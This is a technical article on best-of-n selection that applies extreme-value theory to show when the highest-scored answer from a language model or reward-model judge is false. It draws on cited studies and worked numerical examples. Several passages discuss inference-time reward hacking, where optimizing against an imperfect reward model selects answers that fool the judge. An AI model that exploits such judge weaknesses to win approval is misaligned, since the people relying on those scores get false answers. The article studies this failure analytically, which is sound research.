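# When the Most-Approved Answer Is False: Extreme-Value Analysis of Selection Among True and False Candidates

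## What is being selected when the most-approved answer wins?

In best-of-n selection, a language model or a crowd of people produces n answers to the same question, a judge scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. This simple method often works well, but it can deliver a false answer when true ones were available, even if the judge scores true answers higher on average. The explanation comes from extreme-value theory, the part of probability theory that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample.

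Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) studied an early, clean example of this kind of selection at OpenAI in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. For each test problem, a school arithmetic question that takes two to eight steps, they drew 100 solutions from a language model, scored them with a second model (the "verifier"), and returned the highest-scoring one. With enough training data, this clearly beat taking a single solution from the language model. When they varied the number of solutions, results improved up to about 400 per problem and then got worse. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline to the growing risk of finding a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

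Each of the 100 answers is a *candidate*. In general, there are n candidates, of which k are true and m are false, so n = k + m. The judge gives each candidate an *approval score*, and the candidate with the highest score is the *top-scored answer*. The judge may be a person, a panel or a *reward model*, which OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes as a model trained to predict human preferences, for use when a person would have to check carefully whether a response meets the real objective, such as factual accuracy. The arithmetic verifier differs slightly because it was trained on correctness rather than human preferences. The same mathematics applies to the verifier and the reward model because each gives every candidate a single number.

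People use best-of-n because it is competitive with much more complex methods. OpenAI reports that keeping the best of 64 answers from WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, worked better than training the model with reinforcement learning.

### The base model

The analysis uses a simplified model of this procedure. Within one question, each true candidate's score is drawn from one distribution and each false candidate's score from another, with all draws independent. This fits answers that a language model samples separately and a judge scores separately. It fits badly if the writers copy from each other, or if the judge compares the candidates and adjusts their scores accordingly.

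In the model, every answer is either true or false, never half-right. Researchers usually meet this condition by choosing problems with a checkable final answer. Even then, a solution to an arithmetic problem that reaches the right number by bad reasoning counts as true.

The model assumes that scores are continuous, so ties do not occur. Five-star ratings would violate this assumption. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same model but breaks ties at random.

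If each answer from a language model is true with probability p, the number of true answers, k, varies from one batch of n candidates to the next. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that for large n it is normally safe to treat k as its expected value, np, provided that the chance of a true answer winning does not change sharply with small changes in k.

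### Mean, spread and upper tail

In an invented example, 100 candidates, 50 true and 50 false, are scored on a scale with no fixed top or bottom. The true answers have a *mean*, or ordinary average, of 60, and the false ones have a mean of 50. The true mean minus the false mean, here 10 points, is the *true-answer edge*, written δ. One would hope for a positive δ from a competent judge.

The mean doesn't show how far a group's scores scatter. The usual measure of scatter is the *standard deviation*, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. It is roughly how far a typical score is from the mean. We call it the *spread*, written σ_T for true answers and σ_F for false ones, and assume that σ_T is 10 and σ_F is 20. Both describe answers to a single question. Pooling many questions would inflate them, since a judge may score every answer to an easy question highly, and such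 differences between questions don't affect which answer wins within one question.

Many quantities that add up many small influences follow a *bell curve*, also called the normal or Gaussian distribution. Scores cluster around the mean and thin out symmetrically on both sides. About 68 in 100 fall within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95 within two. About 2.3 in 100 lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, and about 1.3 in 1,000 more than three. The right-hand end of the curve is called the *upper tail*.

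On a shared score axis, the curve for true answers is tall and narrow, with its peak at 60. The curve for false answers peaks at 50 and is half as high and twice as wide. The two overlap heavily. Over most of the range where scores are common, the true answers look better. Far to the right, however, the curve for false answers is higher, because the curve for true answers has already dropped almost to zero.

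| Score above | Share of true answers | Share of false answers | Expected number among 50 true | Expected number among 50 false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 50% | 42 | 25 |
| 60 | 50% | 31% | 25 | 15 |
| 70 | 16% | 16% | 8 | 8 |
| 80 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 90 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 0.07 | 1.1 |

The groups are equal at 70, but above 90 we expect about one false answer and almost certainly no true one. The false group's wide curve extends just as far to the left, so many false answers also score very low. These low scores pull down the false group's mean, which is a large part of why a judge can look good on average. They don't reduce the false group's chance of winning, because only the highest score wins.

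So the edge of 10 points describes typical answers, while the winner tends to score well above the average. Gwern's article *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates how far above the mean the best of n draws from a bell curve lies on average, which is 0.56 standard deviations for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. Winners also tend to have extreme scores when the distribution isn't a bell curve. The chance that 100 independent candidates all miss the top 1 percent of the score distribution is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the winner comes from the top 1 percent about 63 percent of the time. Gui and colleagues calculate that with 64 candidates, about half of all winners come from above the 99th percentile.

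A group's expected best score is its mean plus its standard deviation times the value in the table of expected maxima. The best of 50 draws lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the best true answer scores about 60 + 22.5 = 82.5 and the best false answer about 50 + 45 = 95. The false group's mean is 10 points lower, but its wider spread adds 22.5 points more to its best score. John D. Cook makes the general point in *Variance matters more than mean in the extremes* that a higher mean only moves the point beyond which the wider group dominates the tail further out.

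Real judges sometimes produce two curves like these. Yano and colleagues scored large pools of answers to mathematics and programming problems with several reward models. They found that correct answers had higher mean scores and that, in many settings, incorrect answers had a larger variance (the square of the spread).

OpenAI discusses best-of-n as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here the measure is approval, and selecting the most-approved answer makes it the target. Goodhart's law has several varieties.

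### Mean, pairwise win and maximum

"The judge prefers true answers" can mean three things: true answers have a higher mean score than false ones, a randomly picked true answer usually outscores a randomly picked false one, or the highest-scoring answer is usually true. People confuse these readings, but only the third is about which answer best-of-n selection returns.

In the running example, the readings favour different groups. True answers score 10 points higher on average. In a pairwise comparison, the score of a random true answer minus that of a random false one again follows a bell curve, with mean δ and standard deviation √(σ_T² + σ_F²), which is √(100 + 400) or about 22.4. This difference is above zero, so the true answer wins, in about 67 percent of pairs. Yet with 50 answers of each kind, the highest score usually belongs to a false answer, because the best false answer scores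 95 on average and the best true answer 82.5.

A pairwise advantage helps when there are few candidates. Let w be the probability that a random true answer beats a random false one, and let each candidate be true with probability p. With one candidate, the chance of selecting a true answer is p. With two, it is p², the chance that both are true, plus 2p(1 − p)w, the chance that they differ and the true one wins. The second candidate therefore adds p(1 − p)(2w − 1), which is positive exactly when w exceeds one half. In the example, the chance rises from 50 to about 59 percent. Someone who tried the method with two candidates would see it work and have good reason to try more. In general, according to Yano and colleagues, pairwise comparison determines the effect of adding a second candidate, and the extreme upper tails determine what happens for large n.

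Candidates that win pairwise comparisons equally often can still differ in how often they come first. *Leading the Field* (Evans, Rivest and Stark, 2014) shows this with school league tables, where small schools appear too often among those with the highest average test scores, even if all pupils come from the same population. Averages over fewer pupils vary more, but this usual explanation is incomplete. If scores are symmetric around a common mean, a small school and a large one each have a 50 percent chance of beating the other, so the effect requires at least three schools. The paper proves that among three or more independent competitors with normally distributed scores, equal means and different spreads, the most variable is the most likely to come first, the second most variable is the next most likely, and so on.

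For three competitors they give a formula. The first one's chance of winning is

p₁ = (1/2π) · arccos( −σ₁² / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)(σ₁² + σ₃²)) ).

When one false answer with a spread of 20 competes against two true answers, each with a spread of 10 and the same mean as the false one, the false answer comes first about 40 percent of the time and each true answer about 30 percent, although any two of them are evenly matched head-to-head. This happens because a highly variable answer tends to land either above both rivals or below both. Against one rival the good and bad extremes cancel, but against two, landing above both wins, while landing far below is no worse than landing just below. The false answer is also the most likely to come last, but this doesn't affect best-of-n selection, which uses only the top answer. The two true answers together still win about 60 percent of the time because there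 are two of them, so the calculation has to include the number of candidates on each side as well as the spread.

Another weakness of using means to predict the winner is that they depend on the scale. Gui and colleagues stress that best-of-n selection responds only to the order of the scores, so any transformation that preserves the order leaves the winner unchanged. Suppose two true answers score 4 and 5 and two false ones score 1 and 7. The true answers have the higher mean, 4.5 against 4. Squaring the scores preserves their order but gives the false answers the higher mean, 25 against 20.5. On both scales, the same false answer wins overall, and true answers win two of the four possible true-false pairs. Which group has the higher mean therefore depends partly on the judge's scale. The running example can use δ and spread because it fixes one scale on which both groups follow bell curves.

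Gui and colleagues observe that reward models are assessed by preference accuracy (how often the model puts a pair in the right order), calibration, or the mean margin between good and bad responses. All of these are averages over the whole range of scores, but when n is large, the selected answer's score comes from only a small part of that range, near the top. In one of their simulations, where the noise in the score was greatest for the worst answers, drawing more candidates made the selected answer worse even though pairwise accuracy was about 83 percent.

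According to *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025), the selected answer is correct if the highest score among the correct candidates exceeds the highest score among the incorrect ones. If the judge scores every true answer above every false one, a single true candidate is enough. If the two score distributions are identical, selection does no better than picking a candidate at random. Real judges fall between these two cases. For one multiple-choice mathematics question, Rakhsha and colleagues drew 1,400 answers from a small language model and scored them with a reward model. A single answer was right 30 percent of the time. The score distributions of right and wrong answers overlapped, and although selection raised the success rate well above 30 percent, it stayed below 80 percent even for large numbers of candidates.

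## How likely is the most-approved answer to be false at a given number of candidates?

The *true share at the top* is the probability that the top-scored answer is true, meaning that the best true score beats the best false one. In the running example it is probably low, because the best true score averages 82.5 and the best false score averages 95, but its exact value also depends on how both maxima vary from batch to batch. An exact formula gives this probability for any number of candidates and any continuous score distributions.

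### Fixed numbers of true and false answers

Let F_T(x) be the probability that a true answer scores x or less, and f_T(x) the density, which is the height of the true answers' score curve at x. F_F(x) is the probability that a false answer scores x or less. The highest of k true scores is at most x only if all k scores are, and since the draws are independent, this has probability F_T(x)^k. Its derivative is the density of the best true score:

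k · f_T(x) · F_T(x)^(k−1)

Any of the k true answers may be the best one. It scores x, and the other k − 1 score less. To win overall it must also beat all m false answers, which has probability F_F(x)^m. Adding up over every possible winning score gives

P(top-scored answer is true) = ∫ k · f_T(x) · F_T(x)^(k−1) · F_F(x)^m dx.

The formula gives the known answers in two simple cases. If the judge can't tell true from false, both groups have the same distribution F with density f, and the integrand becomes k · f(x) · F(x)^(k+m−1). This is the derivative of F(x)^(k+m) · k/(k+m), so the integral is k/(k+m). With 30 true answers among 100, the winner is true 30 percent of the time, as in a random pick. With one candidate from each group, the formula reduces to ∫ f_T(x) F_F(x) dx, the probability that a true answer outscores a false one. For bell curves this equals Φ(δ/√(σ_T² + σ_F²)), where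 Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. This gives the pairwise result of 67 percent in the running example.

When the running example is extended to larger batches, numerical integration shows that the winner is true about 47 percent of the time with five answers of each kind and about 10 percent with 50 of each. The judge, the true answers' edge and the even mix of true and false answers are the same in all three cases. Since answers of the same kind are interchangeable, each of the 50 true answers has about a 0.2 percent chance of coming first, and each false one has about a 1.8 percent chance.

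The integral rarely has a closed form. *Asymptotic Probabilities of Attaining the Maximum in Heterogeneous Gaussian Samples* (Zhang, Miao and Mao, 2026) studies it for two groups of normally distributed scores with different spreads. Closed forms exist for two candidates and, when the means are equal, for three, but Zhang and colleagues know of no tractable general one for four or more. A computer can evaluate the integral for any particular k and m. For general statements about large n, people use approximations such as the Gumbel limit.

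### A random number of true answers

When a language model produces the answers, k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Yano and colleagues therefore average the result for a fixed k over all possible values of k.

The average simplifies. Let H(x) = p·F_T(x) + (1 − p)·F_F(x), the probability that a candidate of unknown kind scores x or less. A given candidate is a true winner with score x if it is true, scores x, and outscores the other n − 1 candidates, whatever they are. Any of the n candidates can be that winner, so the true share at the top, now written V_n, is

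V_n = ∫ n · p · f_T(x) · H(x)^(n−1) dx.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula as part of a method for dividing a computing budget between drawing answers and checking them.

Variation in the number of true answers matters most when true answers are rare. Suppose that p is 5 percent, n is 20, and the judge is perfect. The expected number of true answers is one, and the judge would always pick the true answer from a batch with exactly one. But about 36 percent of batches (0.95^20) contain no true answer, so the judge succeeds only about 64 percent of the time. When p is 50 percent and n is 100, k usually lies between 40 and 60, and the fixed-count result is a good approximation.

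The probability p also differs between questions, so one should calculate V_n for each question and then take the average, since using an average p can be badly misleading. Iyengar reports that the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset 27 percent of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct one 96 percent of the time. Using each problem's measured solve rate gives 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. A second model may not help much with these, because the solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, another language model, have a correlation of 0.80 across problems.

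### The share of true answers at each rank

The scores themselves can drop out of the calculation. Give each candidate its *quantile* u, the share of possible answers to the same question that score lower. A candidate at u = 0.99 outscores 99 percent of them. Let Q(u) be the share of true answers among candidates at quantile u. A candidate at u wins if the other n − 1 all fall below u, which has probability u^(n−1), and therefore

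V_n = ∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

This is the previous formula after the substitution u = H(x). Q(u) equals p·f_T(x) divided by p·f_T(x) + (1 − p)·f_F(x), where x is the score at quantile u. The share of true answers at a given rank therefore depends on p and on the relative heights of the two score curves, f_T and f_F, at that score. Gui and colleagues build their analysis on this quantile identity and credit its components to Khalaf and colleagues' *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025).

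The identity depends on the judge only through Q, which depends on the ranking of the answers and not on the scale of the scores. *ROC-N-Reroll* (Dorner et al., 2026) reaches an equivalent conclusion by proving that the accuracy of best-of-n on a question depends exactly on the shape of the judge's ROC curve, which plots the share of true answers above each score threshold against the share of false answers above it. This curve also depends only on ranks.

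V_n depends on the number of candidates only through the weight n·u^(n−1). For n = 1 the weight is uniform, so V_1 is the overall share of true answers. As n grows, the weight concentrates near u = 1. The best of 100 has a 63 percent chance of coming from the top 1 percent, and for any large n the best candidate has about the same chance of coming from the top 1/n. A batch of 10 therefore mostly tests the judge on the tenth of answers it scores highest, and a batch of 1,000 on the top thousandth.

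Gui and colleagues show that if two judges have the same Q everywhere except in the top fraction d of the ranks, their true shares at the top differ by at most 1 − (1 − d)^n, the probability that at least one of the n candidates lands in that fraction. If the judges differ only in the top thousandth, the gap is at most 1 percentage point for 10 candidates but can reach 63 points for 1,000. A trial with 10 candidates could therefore hardly reveal that a judge is very unreliable in the top thousandth. Dorner et al. likewise conclude that results with few candidates generally cannot predict results with many.

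### Why the top of Q decides whether more candidates hurt

Adding a candidate changes the outcome only if the newcomer outscores the current winner. It then replaces a winner from a lower quantile with one from a higher quantile, and the change in the true share depends on how much Q rises or falls between the two. For any quantile u, the current winner of n lies below u with probability u^n, and the newcomer lies above it with probability 1 − u. The value of one more candidate is therefore

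V_(n+1) − V_n = ∫ u^n · (1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the change in Q at u. The weight u^n(1 − u) is always positive and peaks at u = n/(n + 1). Going from 9 candidates to 10 mostly depends on whether Q is rising or falling near the 90th percentile, and going from 99 to 100 on what it does near the 99th.

If Q never falls, every contribution to the integral is zero or positive, so V_n never falls either. Extra candidates therefore do no harm even when the judge is weak and Q barely rises from bottom to top, though the benefit eventually becomes too small to justify generating them.

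Suppose Q rises up to some quantile u* and falls above it. As n grows, the weight u^n shrinks faster at lower quantiles, so each added candidate increases the influence of the falls relative to the rises. Once the falls outweigh the rises, they do so for every larger n. V_n therefore has a single peak, and once an added candidate lowers V_n, no further candidate raises it. If the falls outweigh the rises from the start, the peak is at n = 1, and best-of-n is worse than taking a single answer.

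The *shape-transfer theorem* of Gui and colleagues shows that, for curves with any finite number of turns, V_n changes direction no more often as n increases than Q does as u increases. Their proof adapts Descartes' rule of signs, which limits the number of positive roots of a polynomial by the number of sign changes among its coefficients. Selection can remove turns in Q, such as those around a shallow dip among middling scores, but it can't add any. So if V_n declines anywhere, Q must fall somewhere too.

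This qualifies a claim in the abstract of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that improvement followed by decline is an inevitable property of best-of-n and a broad class of related methods. The decline isn't inevitable for every judge, because a judge with a rising Q never produces it. Most measured Q curves don't fall at the highest scores, though there are exceptions in code generation.

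Most published results are averages over many questions. The identity and the theorem still hold for the average of the Q curves, as long as each answer's quantile is relative to other answers to the same question. But the average can have more turning points than any single curve. If Q turns down early on easy questions and late on hard ones, the averaged V_n may fall, rise and fall again, even though V_n has only one peak on each question.

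Researchers can estimate V_n for every n up to K from a single pool of K scored answers whose truth they know. They rank the answers from lowest to highest score. The best of n random picks from the pool has rank j with probability C(j − 1, n − 1)/C(K, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate of V_n is the average of the truth values, weighted by these probabilities. It can't be reliably extended beyond K. Gui and colleagues prove that for any judge and any pool size, there is a second judge whose V_n is almost the same up to K and then drifts back to the probability that a random pick is true.

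### A judge that fails only in the top 1 percent

In a hypothetical example, 40 percent of the answers that a judge scores in the lower half are true. From the 50th to the 99th percentile, 80 percent are true. In the top 1 percent, only 20 percent are true, perhaps because the judge overrates one persuasive kind of mistake.

Of the answers, 59.4 percent are true. This judge is useful by the usual measures. The average true answer is at the 58th percentile and the average false answer at the 38th, and a random true answer outscores a random false one about 69.5 percent of the time.

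The probability that all n candidates fall below the 99th percentile is 0.99^n, and the probability that all fall in the lower half is 0.5^n. The winner therefore comes from the lower band with probability 0.5^n, from the middle band with probability 0.99^n − 0.5^n, and from the top band with probability 1 − 0.99^n. Multiplying each probability by the band's share of true answers and adding up gives

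V_n = 0.2 + 0.6 · 0.99^n − 0.4 · 0.5^n.

| Candidates | Winner from lower half | Winner from 50th–99th percentile | Winner from top 1% | True share at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.59 |
| 2 | 25% | 73% | 2% | 0.69 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 92.6% | 5.9% | 0.76 |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 82% | 18% | 0.69 |
| 69 | about 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 500 | about 0 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 0.20 |

The first few candidates help because they make the winner more likely to come from the upper half. By the sixth, this gain has almost run out, while the risk of drawing something from the top 1 percent keeps growing. Going from five to six candidates adds 0.4 · 0.5^5 · 0.5, or 0.0063, to the winner's chance of being true because of the rise at the 50th percentile, and subtracts 0.6 · 0.99^5 · 0.01, or 0.0057, because of the fall at the 99th. Going from six to seven adds 0.0031 and subtracts 0.0056, so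 the chance peaks at six. From 42 candidates on, the winner is less likely to be true than an answer picked at random. The *crossover*, the number of candidates beyond which the winner is more likely false than true, is about 69.

Suppose instead that 80 percent of the answers in the top 1 percent were true, as in the band just below it. The pairwise win rate would rise only from 69.5 to 70.8 percent, and a small test of the judge would easily miss the difference. But V_n would become 0.8 − 0.4 · 0.5^n, which never falls as n grows. At 500 candidates, the winner would be true 80 percent of the time instead of 20 percent.

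The same calculation handles tied scores, which the base model excludes. Iyengar derives a version, in the same form as the three-band calculation, for scores that fall into ordered classes, such as star ratings, with ties broken at random. For large n, V_n approaches the share of true answers in the highest class that the judge uses. A coarse scale can therefore do better than a fine one. If the judge in the example could only give a thumbs up to the upper half and a thumbs down to the lower half, 78.8 percent of the answers with a thumbs up would be true. V_n would rise towards 0.788 and stay there, because the judge could no longer single out the bad top 1 percent. If Q were different and the top 1 percent were the most reliable band, the coarse scale would do worse, because it would merge that band with the less reliable one below.

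### Near-duplicate candidates

The formulas so far assume independent candidates, and exact copies are the simplest departure from that assumption. If every answer appears r times with the same score each time, the copies can't raise the maximum, so n candidates behave like n/r independent ones. For the three-band judge, 60 independent candidates give a true share of 0.53, but six answers each appearing ten times give 0.76. Duplication raises the true share in this case because 60 is past the peak. Before the peak, duplication lowers it, so two answers each appearing three times give 0.69, compared with 0.76 for six independent candidates.

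One way to get varied answers from a language model is to vary the prompt, but it is easy to produce near-copies by accident. According to *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025), prompts that rephrase or repeat the question lead to very similar attempts, and the gains from best-of-n vanish. Prompts that suggest different ideas for solving the task worked best.

Copies may also be more common among true candidates than among false ones. A mathematics problem usually has one right final number and many possible wrong ones. Suppose that 30 of 100 solutions reach the right number, the other 70 reach 12 different wrong numbers, and the judge's scores are unrelated to correctness. If the judge scores each written solution separately, the winner is right 30 percent of the time. If it scores only the final number, and always gives the same number the same score, the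 30 right solutions count as one candidate and the 70 wrong ones as 12. The formula with k = 1 and m = 12 then gives a 1/13 chance, or about 8 percent, that the winner is right.

Such concentration is common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 attempts by a small language model at each of 500 mathematics problems. For the median problem, the effective number of different final answers was only about 13. This number is one divided by the sum of the answers' squared shares of the attempts, so rare answers add little to it. Best-of-n selection can still pick a rare wrong answer if it has the highest score. The count of 13 therefore understates the number of competitors even for a judge that scores only final answers. It is of little use for a judge that reads the whole solution, since solutions with the same final answer can receive different scores.

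A better-known correction for dependent samples comes from survey statistics. If any two of n observations have correlation ρ, their average is as precise as an average of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent observations. With ρ = 0.1 this never exceeds ten, however large n becomes. But as Bay and Yearick stress, the correction applies to estimating an average, such as a model's accuracy, and doesn't govern selection. A judge in a generous mood may add 20 points to every answer in a batch. Across batches this makes the scores strongly correlated, yet it leaves the ranking within each batch unchanged, and the winner with it.

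Dependence that affects only one group does change how often a true answer wins. In the running example with 50 answers of each kind, suppose a different person judges each batch and all 50 false answers share one misconception, which convinces some judges but not others. Of the false answers' variance of 400, suppose 300 comes from the judge's reaction to the misconception and 100 from differences between individual answers. False answers' scores still have a mean of 50 and, over all batches, a spread of 20. But the winner is now true about 70 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, because the false answers no longer get 50 separate chances at an extreme score. Their scores rise and fall together, so if a judge sees through the misconception, all the false answers score poorly. Most of the false group's advantage in this example therefore depends on its scores varying independently within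 a batch.

The assumption that truth and falsehood vary independently holds up well for repeated draws from one model. Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs on the same 500 problems and estimated that, after accounting for a problem's difficulty, the correctness of two attempts at it has a correlation of about 0.0007. Their estimate covers correctness, not the judge's scores. Different judges do appear to approve some of the same wrong answers. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fool at least six of eight language-model judges. A second judge of this kind will often approve the same false answer as the first.

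## Can false answers win when both groups are equally spread?

In the running example, false answers win because their scores are more widely spread. If their spread were 10, like that of the true answers, the top-scored answer among 50 of each kind would be true about 94 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. But even with equal spreads, false answers can win if they greatly outnumber true ones, as they may on a hard question. With nine false answers for every true one, and true answers scoring only slightly higher on average, the top-scored answer is usually false for any number of candidates that anyone could draw. Adding candidates improves the odds of a true winner very slowly, because the highest score rises very slowly with n.

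### How the highest score grows

The *Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem* does for maxima roughly what the central limit theorem does for averages. Let M_n be the highest of n independent scores from one distribution. If, for some centres b_n and positive scales a_n, the distribution of (M_n − b_n)/a_n approaches a limit that isn't a single point as n grows, that limit must be one of three types: Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a limit exists. The Fréchet type applies to scores with much heavier tails than the bell curve's, and the Weibull type to scores with a fixed ceiling. Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes*, trace the result to Fisher and Tippett's work of 1928 and to Gnedenko, who established in 1943 exactly when each limit applies.

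Scores that follow a bell curve lead to the *Gumbel distribution*, under which the probability of a value of x or less is exp(−e^(−x)). For a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and spread 1, Zhang and colleagues use the classical centre and scale

b_n = √(2 log n) − (log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n)),  a_n = 1/√(2 log n),

where log is the natural logarithm.

These constants come from the shape of the tail. Far from the mean, the share of a bell curve above a score s is close to e^(−s²/2)/(s√(2π)). The highest of n scores usually lies near the level that one candidate in n exceeds. Setting the share equal to 1/n gives s ≈ √(2 log n), because the exponential dominates. Dividing by s√(2π) makes high scores a little rarer, and the second term of b_n corrects for this.

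Near b_n, the tail probability falls by a factor of about e each time the level rises by a_n. The expected number of candidates above b_n + a_n·x is therefore about e^(−x), so each candidate exceeds that level with probability about e^(−x)/n. All n stay below it with probability about (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n, which tends to the Gumbel distribution, exp(−e^(−x)), as n grows.

The maximum grows slowly with the number of candidates because s is squared in e^(−s²/2). About one draw in 740 lies more than three spreads above the mean, one in 32,000 more than four, and one in 3.5 million more than five. Raising the typical maximum from three spreads to four therefore takes about 43 times as many candidates, and raising it from four to five takes a further factor of 110. Doubling n raises the maximum by roughly 0.69·a_n, which is 0.23 spreads at 100 candidates and 0.13 at a million.

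The Gumbel distribution has a mean of about 0.577, so the limit predicts an average maximum of b_n + 0.577·a_n. The table compares this prediction with the actual average. The actual values for 10, 100 and 10 billion draws come from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, and the other figures follow by arithmetic.

| Draws | Centre b_n | Scale a_n | Average maximum predicted by the limit | Actual average maximum |
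|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.36 | 0.47 | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.37 | 0.33 | 2.56 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 3.74 | 0.23 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| 1 million | 4.77 | 0.19 | 4.88 | 4.86 |
| 10 billion | 6.37 | 0.15 | 6.45 | 6.45 |

Increasing the number of draws from 100 to 10 billion, a factor of a hundred million, raises the average maximum by less than four spreads. The maximum also becomes more predictable, because its standard deviation, about 1.28·a_n, shrinks as the number of draws grows.

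The formula √(2 log n), often quoted alone as the size of the maximum, is a loose upper bound on the average maximum. At 100 draws it gives 3.03, while the actual average is 2.51, and *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* calls it "hopelessly inaccurate in small samples". It is useful for showing how the maximum grows, but less useful for calculating a probability.

### Why the Gumbel approximation improves slowly

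The averages in the table agree well, but the full distribution of the maximum converges much more slowly. Fisher and Tippett noted in 1928 that the distribution of the maximum of a normal sample approaches its limit "with extreme slowness".

The cause is a term that the limit ignores. At the level b_n + a_n·x, the exponent s²/2 in the tail formula becomes

b_n²/2 + a_n·b_n·x + a_n²·x²/2.

The first part sets the overall level. The second produces the factor e^(−x) because a_n·b_n is close to 1. The third equals x²/(4 log n), which does not appear in the Gumbel distribution and halves only when n is squared. At x = 2, it lowers the tail by about 20 percent for 100 candidates and by about 7 percent for a million.

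*On the rate of convergence of normal extremes* (Hall, 1979) proves that even with the best choice of centre and scale, the largest error in the distribution shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n. It bounds the error by 3/log n. *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (Gasull, Jolis and Utzet, 2013) points out that this bound is greater than 1 for up to 20 draws, so it gives no information there.

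Gasull and colleagues also computed the actual errors. With Hall's constants, the largest gap between the true probability and the Gumbel probability is about 15 percentage points at 10 draws, 5.3 at 1,000 and 1.5 at 10 billion. They propose a different pair of constants, with the centre at exactly the level that one draw in n exceeds and a scale of b_n/(1 + b_n²). This reduces the gap to about 1.8 points at 10 draws and 1.5 at 1,000. Much of the error at small n therefore comes from the choice of constants, although no choice makes the error shrink faster than 1/log n.

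The simple formulas for b_n and a_n given above become less accurate than Hall's constants as n grows large. Ma and Tian show that the largest error from the simple formulas shrinks like (log log n)²/(16e·log n), whose numerator grows with n. Direct calculation shows that the largest error is still about 3 percentage points at a million draws.

Yano and colleagues prove that replacing both groups' maxima with their limiting forms changes the probability that a true answer wins by at most the sum of the two groups' errors. With 1,000 answers in each group and Hall's constants, that bound is about 10 percentage points. The actual error may be much smaller, since the approximation is off in similar ways for both maxima. Still, the true shares below come from numerically evaluating the exact formula in the previous section, and the Gumbel limit only helps explain their pattern.

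### The tail odds with equal spreads

When both groups have the same spread, that spread can serve as the unit of score, with the false mean set to zero. True scores then follow a bell curve around δ and false scores follow one around 0, both with a spread of 1. An edge of 0.5 means half a spread, which would be 5 points on the running example's scale if the common spread were 10.

The *tail odds* are the odds that a candidate with a given high score is true. By Bayes' rule, they equal the odds before anyone sees the score, k/m, times the ratio of the two curves' heights at s. That ratio is e^(−(s−δ)²/2) divided by e^(−s²/2). The squares of s cancel, which leaves

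tail odds at score s = (k/m) · exp(δs − δ²/2).

Because the squares cancel, the exponent rises in a straight line with s. A higher score is always better evidence of truth, and each extra spread multiplies the odds by e^δ. That factor is 2.7 for an edge of one spread but only 1.22 for an edge of 0.2. (With unequal spreads the squares don't cancel, and the wider group eventually takes over the tail.)

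The share of true answers therefore keeps rising with the score, and extra candidates never lower the true share at the top. Gui and colleagues prove this more generally for scores that equal an answer's quality plus independent bell-shaped noise. They show that expected quality rises with the score at a rate equal to the remaining variance in quality at that score, divided by the variance of the noise. For answers that are either true or false, the true share Q rises by δ·Q(1 − Q) per spread. When one candidate in ten is true and δ is 0.2, that is only 1.8 percentage points per spread, and raising the top score by a whole spread takes a great many candidates.

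The Gumbel limit gives the long-run pace. The best true score is about δ + b_k + a_k·Z_T and the best false score about b_m + a_m·Z_F, where Z_T and Z_F are independent Gumbel variables. For large n the two scales are nearly equal, and b_k − b_m is about log(k/m)/√(2 log n). The difference of two independent Gumbel variables follows the logistic distribution, which turns the comparison into simple odds:

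odds that the winner is true ≈ (k/m) · exp(δ√(2 log n)).

If k/m stays fixed, these odds grow without limit, so the true share at the top tends to 1 for any positive edge. But exp(δ√(2 log n)) grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, even n^(1/100).

Yano and colleagues reach an equivalent law. They classify equal spreads with a higher true mean as a case where the correct tail dominates and best-of-n improves steadily, and they describe the convergence to perfect accuracy as polynomial in n, apart from slower-varying corrections. With equal spreads, however, the constant part of their exponent is zero. The remaining correction, δ√(2/log n), shrinks as n grows, so the convergence is slower than polynomial. By contrast, with one candidate in ten true on average, a perfect judge would fail on only about 0.003 percent of batches of 100.

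### Nine false answers for every true one

Suppose exactly one candidate in ten is true. For three sizes of edge, the table shows the share of top-scoring answers that are true and, for comparison, the probability that a random true answer outscores a random false one. All figures are calculated from the base model.

| Edge δ, in spreads | True answer wins a pair | 10 candidates | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | Even odds at about |
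|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 13% | 15% | 19% | 22% | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| 0.5 | 64% | 20% | 27% | 42% | 54% | 180,000 |
| 1 | 76% | 34% | 53% | 83% | 94% | 70 |

With an edge of 0.2, the judge scores true answers higher on average, and adding candidates always makes a true winner more likely. Yet with a million candidates, 78 percent of winners are still false. If the edge is small, false answers can win because there are many more of them, even if their scores vary no more than those of true answers.

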